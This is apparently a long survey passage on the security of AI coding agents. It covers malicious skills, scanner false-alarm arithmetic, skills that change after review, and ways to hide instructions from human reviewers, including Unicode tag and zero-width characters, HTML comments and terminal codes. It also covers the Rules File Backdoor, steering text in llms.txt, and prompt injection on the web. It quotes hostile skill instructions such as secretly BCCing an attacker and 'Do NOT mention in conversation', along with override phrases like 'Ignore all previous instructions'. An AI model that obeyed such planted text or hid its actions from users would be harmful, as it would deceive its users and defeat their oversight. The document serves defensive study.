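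For the main test, the researchers randomly sampled 3,000 pairs of a skill and its repository, using skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own model-based analysis had rated as high risk. They could download 2,887 of the pairs. A language model compared each skill with the repository's README and up to three other files from the repository, and judged whether the project as a whole looked malicious. Of the downloaded pairs, 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

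The 0.52% is a share of pairs that two scanners had already flagged, not of all skills. It also leaves out ClawHub, because skills there have no linked GitHub repository, and ClawHub is where Wang, Wang and colleagues found the most malicious skills. Outside ClawHub, the result suggests that most alarms were false. Two researchers separately read 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them harmless, which supports this interpretation, but the sample is small.

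The method is weak against a careful attacker, who could write a convincing project around a malicious skill. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the context as one more piece of evidence. The method costs about one US cent per skill, so a marketplace could afford to run it on every skill its scanners flag.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a marketplace has the same 98,380 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues examined, and exactly 157 are malicious. If its scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, it will flag about 149 malicious skills and 1,964 harmless ones.

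| | Skills | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 157 | 149 | 8 |
| Harmless | 98,223 | 1,964 | 96,259 |
| Total | 98,380 | 2,113 | 96,267 |

Only 149 of the 2,113 alarms, or about 7%, are correct, so a reviewer would have to read about 14 flagged skills to find one malicious skill. The percentage is low because malicious skills are rare, not because the scanner is poor. If half the skills in the marketplace were malicious, 98% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct.

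For half of its alarms to be correct, the scanner in the example above could wrongly flag at most about 0.15% of harmless skills. In a test by Wang, Wang and colleagues on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, six scanners wrongly flagged between 5% and 50% of the harmless ones. Their own scanner had the lowest rate, 5%, and caught 92% of the malicious skills. At those rates, only about 3% of its alarms in the example would be correct.

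In their large scan, however, 400 of the scanner's 620 alarms were correct (65%). The 220 false alarms were about 0.15% of all the skills, compared with 5% in the test. The test's harmless skills were popular ones from ClawHub, which may contain more installation steps and automation than average, and such steps can resemble an attack. A false-alarm rate from a small test is therefore a poor guide to a scanner's performance on a whole marketplace. Scanners also miss real attacks. Of the 400 malicious skills, 262 were on three marketplaces that already ran security checks.

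Users who scan their own skills have the same problem on a smaller scale. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran NVIDIA's open-source scanner on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at the firm Workloft. They read all 276 high or critical alarms it raised and found nothing malicious. Seven alarms correctly identified a risky setting or practice, and the other 269 were false. Some of the false alarms came from skills that quote a well-known attack phrase to warn the agent against it. The scanner did block 9 of 10 malicious skills they had written as a test, so it was useful, but only to people willing to check all the alarms.

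Few users will do that. ClawHub's scanners would show them a warning on two of every five skills, and someone who sees that many warnings will probably learn to install skills despite them. Popularity is not a dependable substitute. Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 4.6% of the least downloaded skills in their ClawHub sample and 2.0% of the most downloaded, but they found no trend with popularity on skillsmp.com. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that attackers can inflate download counts.

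### Data thieves and agent hijackers

Liu, Chen and colleagues found that most of the 157 malicious skills use one of two methods. The skills they call data thieves download and run a program from elsewhere, while those they call agent hijackers contain instructions meant to override the agent's safety rules or the user's wishes. Of the 157 skills, 110 (70.1%) use only the first method, 16 (10.2%) use only the second, eight use both and 23 use neither.

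A data thief typically collects passwords and access keys and sends them to a server the attacker controls. One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills, each posing as a tool for a different well-known brand. The 85 skills share 26 identical lines, including the slogan "Your credentials, your choice" and a promise never to transmit the user's passwords. They also install a program from the attacker's server.

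An agent hijacker uses the model itself to do the harm. One skill for handling email directs the agent to add an attacker's address to the BCC field of messages. It forbids the agent to ask the user's permission and adds, "Do NOT mention in conversation - just include it". Another, for the messaging service Slack, bans the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. A third poses as a safety product called AI Truthfulness Enforcer and declares that its rules cannot be bypassed.

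Eight skills combine the two methods, fewer than the 18 or so expected if the methods were unrelated. The researchers conclude that attackers follow two separate strategies and that marketplaces need separate checks for each. Software that monitors running programs can catch a data thief, but it may not flag an agent that sends an email with one extra recipient. The advice is sound, but the statistical evidence for two strategies is weaker than it looks. More than half of the skills come from one publisher, and most of those are data thieves, so the pattern partly reflects a single campaign.

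Instructions to keep secrets from the user, such as the one in the email skill, are particularly damaging to oversight. A user who hasn't read SKILL.md relies on the agent's messages to learn what it did. If the skill tells the agent to hide what it did, the user loses that source too and may have no reason to look for another. Anyone who read such an instruction would see an obvious warning sign, but the user is the person least likely to open the file.

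Liu, Chen and colleagues counted 20 secrecy instructions, 60 attempts to override other instructions, and 33 uses of threatening or coercive language. The secrecy instructions could appear in at most 20 skills, so at least 137 of the 157 contain none. A marketplace could reasonably send any skill with a secrecy instruction to a human reviewer, but this would catch only a small part of the problem. The counts also don't measure how often models obey the instructions in these files.

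A broader sign is a mismatch between a skill's description and what the skill does. The researchers found an undisclosed capability in 115 of the 157 skills (73.2%), most often a connection to an outside server. They consider this comparison the best single check, because an honest developer has little reason to leave a function out of the description. But Pandey and colleagues found that most tool lists understate what a skill can do, which suggests that honest developers also leave things out through carelessness and that the check would raise false alarms of its own.

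VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) also examines concealment. For a separate post earlier that month, the third in its series on malicious skills, VirusTotal analysed 35,878 submitted skills. Submitted skills are not a random sample of what marketplaces offer, so the collection is better suited to studying attackers' methods than to estimating how common malicious skills are.

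### A test skill that changed after the checks

In June 2026 the security firm AIR demonstrated that a skill can become dangerous without any change to its own text. The firm built a skill called brand-landingpage, which interviews users about their brand and designs a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. Its SKILL.md file linked to setup documentation on a site that AIR controlled. After the skill passed the marketplace's checks, AIR replaced the linked page's contents with new instructions.

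Most of what is known about the result comes from AIR. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement. AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts, and that every scanner it tried rated the skill safe. By design, the new instructions did no serious damage and collected only users' email addresses, although the users presumably did not know that they were part of a test. AIR sells security products, and a large number makes its demonstration more impressive.

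Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the public traces of the test. Hoppe found the pull request that added the skill to a popular GitHub repository, the review of that request and the file itself, which was still there on September 23, three months after AIR published its report. The file matches AIR's description. It contains the link to the false documentation site and an instruction for the agent to treat that site as the authority on setup. These records confirm that a project accepted the skill and kept it, but not how many agents used it.

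Hoppe also points out that the rest of the file is good practice. A new product's documentation changes often, so it makes sense for a skill to send the agent to the current version and to handle the installation without bothering the user with details. Only the address was wrong, and to catch this a reviewer would have had to know which site belonged to Google.

This is a case of drift, like an edited tool description. Criminals have done it more simply, by changing the skill itself. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code to steal passwords, and that one family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. The finding came from Zenity (2026), which announced it together with a new skill-scanning service.

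Many honest skills can also change later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills, and 21% of the malicious ones they had confirmed, rely on outside material that can control the agent when the skill runs. For example, the skill for Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, checks for new versions of its own instructions and downloads them. The site's operator could therefore send new instructions to the agents of all 1.5 million users. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 2,871 skills declare an outside dependency, and 99% of these don't specify a fixed version for at least one, so someone else's update can change what the skill does.

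Someone can take over a skill without its author's knowledge. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory send users to GitHub for many of their skills. If the owner of a GitHub repository changes their account name, a stranger can sometimes register the old name and take over the repository's address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven repositories exposed in this way, and one of the skills had 2,032 downloads. They registered the abandoned account names to keep attackers out, and advised the marketplaces to store and distribute their own copies of skills, as ClawHub does.

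Removing a malicious skill is also harder when it exists in many places. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that AIR counted 487 public repositories still carrying one attacker's files on November 26, after the original account was gone. Most were copies made by other GitHub users. A marketplace that stores its own copies can permanently delete a bad skill from its catalogue and ensure that users receive the text its reviewers saw. Storing copies would not have stopped AIR's test, because the text of that skill never changed.

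## How instructions are hidden from human readers

A reviewer can read the right version of a file from top to bottom and still miss an instruction in it. The reviewer sees what a program displays, but the model usually receives the stored characters, and the two can differ. A hidden instruction is one that the model receives but a person looking at the usual display does not see.

### Why the screen and the model differ

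Computers store text as numbered characters from Unicode, a standard covering nearly all writing systems, symbols and emoji. To display a text, a program draws a shape for each character, applies formatting such as colour and shows as much as fits in the window. Agent software generally skips these steps and splits the stored characters into tokens for the model.

Some characters are invisible because they only control how nearby characters look or behave, but they can still reach the model. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, ran 130 invisible characters through ten tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Nine tokenizers kept all 130, and the tenth ignored only six. The researchers want authors to be able to mark documents invisibly and check later whether somebody trained a model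 on them; they were not planning an attack.

Invisible characters also survive copying. Li and colleagues posted 130 of them on GitHub, Wikipedia, Reddit and LinkedIn, and recovered them all from each site by copy and paste. PDF files preserved at most 20. A programmer who copies a useful rule from a website can therefore copy a hidden instruction with it.

### The main methods

Unicode's "tag" characters include an invisible counterpart for every basic English letter, digit and punctuation mark. An attacker can replace each character of an instruction with its counterpart, so that "Reply VIOLET" becomes 12 characters that take up no space on screen. Zero-width characters can also carry a message. The attacker uses one as 0 and another as 1 and spells each character in eight binary digits, so the same instruction needs 96 characters.

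Other characters change the order in which text appears. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, and Unicode has control characters for mixing them with English. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) explains that an attacker can use these characters to swap parts of a line on the screen. In source code, this can make a working command look like part of a comment. The reader still sees all the text, but in a different order from the one the model receives.

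HTML comments are notes in a page's source that browsers do not display. A comment in a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) is therefore invisible on the page, but an agent that loads the issue's source may receive it. Microsoft (2026) found real attempts at prompt injection hidden this way in public repositories. On the wider web, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found that about 70% of 15,387 injected instructions were in parts of a page that browsers don't display.

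Command-line agents run in a terminal, a text window that changes its display in response to short codes mixed in with the text. *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how a tool can use these codes to hide text from the user. The codes can turn text white on a white background, clear the screen, or move the cursor back so that later text covers an instruction. In one demonstration, a tool returned an ordinary description of the user's computers with an invisible line about where to download Python packages, and the model then recommended the attacker's server. The company tested an early version of Claude Code that Anthropic replaced long ago, so the demonstration shows how the method works but not whether it works on current software.

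Ordinary formatting can hide text in web pages and documents. An author can give text the same colour as the background, shrink it to zero size or place it beyond the edge of the page. Software that extracts the plain text for a model discards this formatting, so the hidden text looks the same as the rest. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found malicious websites that hid instructions with formatting, and mentions hidden prompts in CVs and academic papers.

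An instruction can also go unseen without any trick. An approval dialog may cut off a long input, as Cursor's did in Invariant Labs' demonstration. Few people read a long file to the end, where the malicious section was in the hostile AGENTS.md that Forever Security found. HEAL Security, summarising Unit 42's data, reports that visible plain text was the most common way to deliver an injection on a web page, accounting for 37.8% of cases. Attackers put the text in the page footer, where most users never look. Hiding instructions inside HTML attributes accounted for 19.8% and formatting tricks for 16.9%.

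Sometimes the model receives a shortened text. Claude Code limits the size of a CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder. For a model with a 200,000-token context window, the limit is 40,000 characters. If the file is longer, Claude Code gives the model only the beginning and a note to read the rest, so a rule that a team approved may never reach the model.

### Reverse CAPTCHA

A model that receives an invisible instruction may not decode it, and may not follow it even if it does. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured how often models do both. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to admit people and keep out programs. Graves reversed the idea by testing models on text that they can process but people can't see.

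The experiment, published in February 2026, used 30 trivia questions. Graves hid an instruction between the first and second words of each question, using either tag characters or zero-width characters. Each instruction was to give a particular wrong answer. A response counted as compliant only if it contained that wrong answer and not the correct one.

Graves also varied how much help the model received. At the first level, the model had no hint that the question contained anything unusual. At the second, the system prompt identified the invisible characters as an encoded instruction but did not explain the code. At the third, it gave the complete decoding rules. The fourth kept those rules but made the hidden text more aggressive by including the words "Ignore all previous instructions".

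Five models attempted the questions, each with and without a tool for running Python code. Most conditions had three attempts per question. There were 8,308 outputs, including those for control questions with no hidden text. In the table, the figures for the code tool combine both encodings and all four hint levels, and the figures for each encoding combine runs with and without the tool.

| Model | Without code tool | With code tool | Zero-width characters | Tag characters |
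|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The code tool greatly increased compliance because the model could write a short program to turn the characters back into letters. But the high averages depend on the three of four levels that included a hint. Without a hint, compliance was at most 1.1% when the model had no tool and between 0% and 11% when it had one. With both the tool and a hint, compliance reached 98–100% in the worst combinations.

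The effect of the more aggressive wording varied by model. It lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, perhaps because their developers had trained them to resist that familiar phrase. It raised compliance from 43.7% to 59.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The scoring did not count a response that gave both answers as compliance, so the figures may understate how often the hidden text had an effect. Graves also ranks the models using lower figures, such as 47.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and labels them as results with the tool. That label is probably a mistake, because the figures are close to the average of the runs with and without the tool.

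The high rates show that these models could decode invisible text when the prompt explained or pointed out the code, but not that they would do so after coming across such text on a web page. An attacker who controls only the page can't add decoding rules to the system prompt, and Graves uses the results without hints to measure that risk.

Graves also considers an attacker who controls part of the prompt, such as a tool description. This attacker could supply the decoding rules, but could usually also write the hostile instruction there in plain words. Hiding the instruction would be useful mainly if someone were likely to read the description and the decoding rules looked harmless, for instance like instructions for checking a document's watermark.

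OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models newer than the five tested. These might be better at decoding hidden text or at refusing to follow it, but the experiment can't show which.

### The Rules File Backdoor

Unlike a trivia question, an instruction file is meant to give a model instructions. In March 2025, the security company Pillar Security published an attack that puts invisible text in such a file. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) calls it the "Rules File Backdoor".

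Pillar wrote a rule file for Cursor that appeared to contain harmless advice on web pages. Invisible characters in the file encoded an instruction to add a script from an attacker's website. The hidden text described the script as a security requirement and, as in some malicious skills, included an instruction not to mention it to the user. When Pillar asked Cursor to "Create a simple HTML only page", the agent added the script without mentioning it in its reply. Pillar demonstrated the same attack on GitHub Copilot.

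The attack could spread through the public collections where programmers share rule files. Pillar found that GitHub's page for approving a pull request did not display the invisible characters either, so a maintainer could read every visible line of a proposed rule and still approve hidden text.

This result seems to conflict with the near-zero compliance that Graves found without hints, possibly because Pillar used different products and put the text in a file of instructions, which a model might be more likely to follow. Pillar gives no success rate, so its demonstrations show that the attack worked but not how reliably. The company sells AI security products and offers a scanner for rule files.

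Karliner reports how both vendors replied. Pillar told Cursor about the attack on February 26, and Cursor replied on March 6 that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar then sent a more detailed demonstration, but Cursor did not change its position. GitHub replied on March 12, the day it received the report, that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

GitHub's answer is partly persuasive, because a careful programmer could have found the added script in the finished page. But it addresses only the agent's output. Someone who deleted the script would not have known that a rule file had caused it, and the agent could add it again to the next page.

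Pillar's own article contains a harmless example of hidden text. In its list of references, the name of a tool ends with invisible tag characters that spell out a request for 20 evil emoji and a joke about getting hacked. Pillar may have put them there deliberately or copied them along with the name.

### Warnings, filters and raw text

On May 1, 2025, GitHub introduced a warning for files that contain hidden Unicode text. GitHub (2025) recommends opening the file in an editor that highlights the characters, such as Visual Studio Code, and checking whether they are necessary. The announcement, which links to Pillar's report, describes a warning on a file's contents. It does not mention the pull request page, where Pillar had found that the characters were invisible.

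A warning on GitHub's website leaves the text unchanged and relies on a person to investigate. It also has no effect on an agent that loads the file without anyone opening it there.

Another approach is to remove hidden text before the model receives it, so that the model gets only what a person could have seen. But many invisible characters have legitimate uses. Emoji that show a family or a person with a profession are often several emoji combined by a zero-width joiner, and without it they appear separately. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales use tag characters. Several Indic scripts need joiners to produce the right letter forms, Persian uses a zero-width character inside ordinary words, and right-to-left text may need direction marks to appear in the correct order. A filter that removes all of these characters would damage the writing of millions of people to stop a rare attack.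 It would also erase the marks that Li and colleagues want authors to put in their work.

Graves recommends looking for the patterns that hidden messages produce, such as 96 zero-width characters in a row, which no normal word or emoji contains. An attacker could evade this check by spreading the message out, much as Li and colleagues insert their marks in groups of four characters throughout a document. Graves also suggests watching for agents that write code to decode invisible characters, since few ordinary tasks require it.

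Showing people the raw text reveals sentences hidden in comments or by formatting tricks. It helps less with invisible characters, which stay invisible unless the editor marks them. For terminal codes, Trail of Bits recommends replacing the character that starts each code with a visible placeholder, so that the terminal displays the code as odd-looking text instead of carrying it out.

Each defence covers only some of the methods:

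| Method | GitHub's warnings | Filter before the model | Raw text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Yes | Yes, with damage to some emoji and scripts | Only if the editor marks them |
| Reordering characters | Yes | Yes, with damage to some right-to-left text | Only if the editor marks them |
| HTML comments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Terminal codes | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if the viewer doesn't carry them out |
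| Matching colours | No | Only if the filter examines formatting | Yes |
| Long or truncated plain text | No | No | Yes, if the person reads that far |

Filters for invisible text also miss look-alike characters. An attacker can replace a letter in a web address with an almost identical character. heise online's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co* explains that the change is not recognisable in a code editor but leads to a different address. Stenberg (2025), who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, raised the problem in *Detecting malicious Unicode*. When a reader pointed to GitHub's new warning, Stenberg answered that it did not help in this case because nothing is hidden. The curl project added its own automated check. A look-alike character in a skill's download link could send an agent to the attacker's website.

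### What current products remove

GitHub has published the most detail about its handling of hidden text. In security principles from November 2025, it commits to showing the files that supply an agent's context and to trying to remove anything invisible or masked before the agent receives it. For example, according to GitHub's *Risks and mitigations*, the company does not pass HTML comments in issues to Copilot's coding agent.

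Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) describes how outside researchers attacked the Copilot agent by hiding an instruction in a GitHub issue. They confirmed that GitHub removed HTML comments before Copilot received the text, so they searched GitHub's formatting guide for another way to hide it. They ended up with a malicious issue and a pull request that contained a backdoor, a secret way into the program.

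GitHub's *Application card* says the filter covers hidden characters in issues and comments, but does not say it covers files in the repository, where instruction files are. GitHub's other products did not always have the same protection. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that a researcher at Legit Security used hidden comments to influence the answers Copilot Chat gave other users. Combined with a second weakness, the comments let him extract access keys from private repositories.

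Claude Code handles HTML comments in a CLAUDE.md file differently depending on how it reads the file. When it loads the file at the start of a session, it removes comments that stand as separate blocks but keeps those inside code blocks. Anthropic presents this as a way for maintainers to leave notes without using up the context window, but it also keeps instructions hidden in the removed comments from reaching the model. If the agent opens the same file with its file-reading tool, for instance to review a proposed change, the model receives all the comments.

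Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs the agent automatically on issues and pull requests, has a broader filter that removes HTML comments, invisible characters, hidden HTML attributes and image alt text. Anthropic warns that attackers may find new ways around the filter and recommends checking the raw content from outside contributors before the agent processes it. This advice is not easy to follow for projects that use the agent so that maintainers don't have to read every issue.

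The best evidence about OpenAI comes from a test in which Li and colleagues asked three chatbots, including the free web version of ChatGPT, to repeat a text containing the 130 invisible characters. DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat reproduced all 130 when the researchers typed the text in. ChatGPT reproduced 32, or 33 when the researchers gave it the text as a file. The test can't show whether ChatGPT removed the others before or after the model processed them.

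Unicode has 97 invisible tag characters, and 130 minus 97 leaves 33, so ChatGPT's filter may remove those tag characters and let almost everything else through. A similar filter could explain why GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions in tag characters in Graves's experiment, although Graves suspects the cause is a difference in tokenizers. That experiment used OpenAI's API, which may not have the same filters as ChatGPT, and neither study tested Codex.

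Neither study tested Google's Gemini either, so their results are no guide to how Google's products handle invisible characters.

Even a good filter protects only the product that uses it. If Claude Code removes a comment from the CLAUDE.md text it gives its model, the comment is still in the repository's copy, and another agent that loads the file may pass the comment to its own model.

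## Web pages and documents aimed at AI readers

Website owners can openly publish text for AI models in an llms.txt file. Anyone can open the file in a browser, but few people do, and most AI models don't load these files either.

### What llms.txt specifies

Howard proposed the llms.txt format because ordinary web pages surround their information with menus, advertisements and scripts, which use up a model's context window. It uses Markdown, a simple way of marking headings and links in plain text. Only a title is required, but the owner can follow it with a short summary, notes on the site, and lists of links with a remark on each. The file can cover a whole site or only the pages in one folder.

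The llms.txt file for FastHTML, a Python library for building websites, is a typical example. It links to a quick-start guide and other documentation, and includes a warning that FastHTML is not compatible with the syntax of FastAPI, a library that partly inspired it. Without the warning, a coding agent that knows FastAPI well might use FastAPI syntax by mistake.

An llms.txt file cannot keep out crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Crawlers don't have to load it, and rules on access belong in robots.txt.

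### What the files contain

Common Crawl, which maintains a large public archive of the web, requested llms.txt from about five million websites in July 2026, most of them chosen at random from those it could reach. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) describes the 584,107 files collected, a small share of which are longer companion files called llms-full.txt.

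68% of the files came from templates, and the site builder Wix alone accounts for 41%. A few software companies therefore write much of this text, and many site owners may not know they publish it. About 45% of the files mention MCP, nearly all because Wix adds a line directing agents to one of its services.

Half of the files (49.9%) have the full structure of title, summary and lists of links, but only 33% describe what the links lead to. The structure is also a poor guide to usefulness. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, generates files for unused domains, and all 14,711 of them have a title and a summary but no links, only an advertisement for the domain.

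Some files contain mistakes that a reader would have caught in one pass. About 1.4% have traces of a chatbot, most often an unfilled placeholder such as "[Insert company name]". Another 287 contain citation codes that ChatGPT leaves when someone copies an answer from the browser.

The llms.txt file at proform.com lists CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, among the AI crawlers that the site's robots.txt blocked as of June 2026. When Common Crawl checked in August, robots.txt did not mention CCBot and allowed it under a general rule for all crawlers. Common Crawl describes the mismatch as drift, although the llms.txt entry may have been wrong from the start. Both files are public, and comparing them would take a minute.

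Thirty-two files describe CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, as blocked. Common Crawl could check robots.txt for 31 of those sites, and none blocked the crawler from the whole site. The error matters most to the site's owner, who may believe that the site has opted out of Common Crawl's archive.

Common Crawl also searched for text meant to influence the model. It found mild steering, such as advice to focus on certain pages, in 3,793 files (0.65%). Another 102 files contained promotional instructions, such as always recommending the owner's product or never mentioning competitors. Common Crawl's staff read all ten files that matched the most severe category, classic prompt injection. Six were false alarms, including documentation on how language models work. The four genuine injections were a security researcher's labelled test, a request to become a catgirl, a joke about poisoning crawlers'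 logs, and an order to bark like a dog and fetch another file.

These counts are minimums because the search relied on fixed phrases. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, used a language model to look for steering text on popular sites and found proportionally more. Of 6,648 popular domains, 1,144 had an llms.txt file. About 70 of those files (roughly 6%) contained instructions for models to describe the site in a particular way, prefer its pages to outside sources, or recommend its products. Popular sites may include steering text more often, but the difference in methods probably explains part of the gap.

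Chen and colleagues then tested whether 66 of these directions work. They gave six open models a site's homepage and its llms.txt, once with the direction and once without it, and asked questions an ordinary user might ask. The share of answers that followed the direction was about 7 percentage points higher when it was included. The direction should make a difference on these questions, so its effect on others is presumably smaller.

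### Who reads them

Directions in an llms.txt file can influence a model's answer only if the model receives the file, which seems to be rare. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) examined 137,210 domains that use the web analytics service of Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. Of these, 28% published an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests from people or programs in May 2026.

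The other 3%, about 1,100 files, received roughly 22,000 requests, 96% of them from automated visitors. Named AI tools made only 19.5% of the requests, and tools for checking or studying llms.txt files made another 12%. Slack's link previewer fetched the files more often than the crawler for Perplexity, an AI search engine. A fetched file may never reach a model, so 19.5% is an upper limit on use by AI.

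Ahrefs has a commercial interest in how site owners try to attract AI tools, and Linehan's article promotes the Ahrefs product that supplied the data. Ahrefs crawlers made 10.6% of the requests. Still, advising site owners to ignore a fashionable file doesn't obviously help the company sell search tools, and the sample is far larger than the single-site logs others have published.

Adoption rates differ mainly because researchers sampled different sites. Linehan treats the 28% as an upper bound because Ahrefs' customers know more about search marketing than most site owners. The rate was 17% among the popular domains Chen and colleagues studied and 11.7% in Common Crawl's sample of reachable sites. The Web Almanac, an annual survey of the web, reported about 2% for 2025, and the search software company Sistrix estimated a rate below 0.005% for all websites.

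Estimates of llms.txt adoption also depend on what counts as a file. In Common Crawl's sample, 22% of requests for llms.txt succeeded, but nearly half of those returned something other than plain text, often an ordinary web page. Some sites returned their robots.txt. Counting every successful response would have almost doubled the reported adoption rate of 11.7%. Without the files that Wix generates automatically, the rate would be only about 7%.

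A hostile llms.txt is currently a small risk for most people because AI tools rarely read these files, so an instruction planted in a randomly chosen one will probably never reach a model. Linehan found that AI tools never requested files that did not exist, which suggests they load an llms.txt only after a link or a user points them to it.

The risk is higher for programmers. Agents and the services that supply them made 10.5% of the requests, compared with 1.1% for AI search tools, and Claude Code was among the most frequent AI visitors. John Mueller of Google has called llms.txt a "temporary crutch" for coding tools that read software documentation. These agents can often edit files and run commands, so the models most likely to read an llms.txt are among those that could do the most damage by following a bad one.

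### Prompt injection on the public web

Agents visit ordinary web pages far more often, so those pages are a better place for an injection. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions". They found 27,860 matches.

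Many of the matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had to separate real instructions from quoted ones. They automatically accepted any match in an HTTP header, the technical information sent with a page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. They grouped the remaining matches by similarity and inspected them, opening pages in a browser when necessary. Two reviewers divided the work and cross-checked 200 entries from each other's share.

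The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. To learn more about the injections, they added examples from two search engines for internet-connected computers, which brought the total to 15,387. The larger number can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers searched those sources specifically for them.

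At least 87% of the injections were invisible to people, and about half were in HTTP headers. A model that receives only a page's text would never get an instruction in a header.

In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions. The table groups the 15,387 injections by apparent aim. One injection can have several aims, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

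| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's work | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return a series of random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this text |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore previous instructions and do something else |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Treat this page as the authoritative source |
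| Steal information | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

Most of the injections seem to come from site owners who want to keep AI crawlers away or spoil the data they collect. Theft is very rare. The injections are repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. Many are also old. Of the affected pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had an injection.

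To test whether the injections work, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, each in four formats. The models followed the injection in about 1.6% of the 5,200 runs. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given only the page's text. Rates were lower when models received the full page code, partly because the page was often too long for the model to produce a usable answer. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't show what the injections could make an agent do.

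Google searched Common Crawl's archive for prompt injections and reported in April 2026 that most were pranks, attempts to deter AI visitors, search promotion or harmless guidance on how to summarise a page. One sent AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. Google found few malicious injections, and those were crude. The number it counted rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it published no totals, so the increase could be only a few pages.

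Both searches depended on known phrases and would have missed subtler wording. Common Crawl also skips sites that require a login, which excludes most social media.

### Links that plant recommendations

A company can also use a visitor's click to deliver text to an AI assistant. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant and fills in a request to summarise the article. Microsoft (2026) found that some companies add a second request, for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

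Some assistants save facts about their users and use them in later conversations. If the assistant saves the company's claim, it may recommend the company weeks later, when the user asks an unrelated question and has forgotten the button.

In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including health and financial services companies and one security vendor. The most aggressive prompts contained paragraphs of advertising for the assistant to remember. Site owners need little skill to copy the method because a free software package, CiteMET, supplies ready-made buttons.

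Microsoft shows that companies are using links to try to get AI assistants to save text, but not how often this works, because it reports no figures for how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the text. Results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft makes one of the assistants, Copilot, and sells the security software it recommends for finding these links.

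The company's request arrives in the user's own message, so it has the same authority as a real instruction, just as a hostile line in a CLAUDE.md file does.

The text is not completely hidden, since the address appears when the user points at the button and the prompt appears in the assistant's input box. In Copilot, users can also view and delete saved memories. But a person who clicks a button instead of reading an article is unlikely to check the web address behind it.

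### Pages served only to AI visitors

A website can also give AI visitors a different page from the one people see. It can identify them by the User-Agent, a name that programs normally send when they request a page. ChatGPT's is "ChatGPT-User" when it fetches a page for someone. Serving different content according to the visitor is called cloaking, and websites have long used it to deceive search engines. A person who clicked on a search result would at least see the real page, whereas the user of an AI assistant may see only the assistant's answer.

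In October 2026, Chen and colleagues measured how often 4,705 popular sites change their pages depending on which program requests them. They requested each page under 15 names, including those of AI tools, search engines and other programs, and three times as the browser Chrome. They repeated the Chrome request because pages also change on their own. A simple comparison flagged differences between two Chrome requests on 7.2% of sites, which fell to 0.9% after the researchers allowed for such changes.

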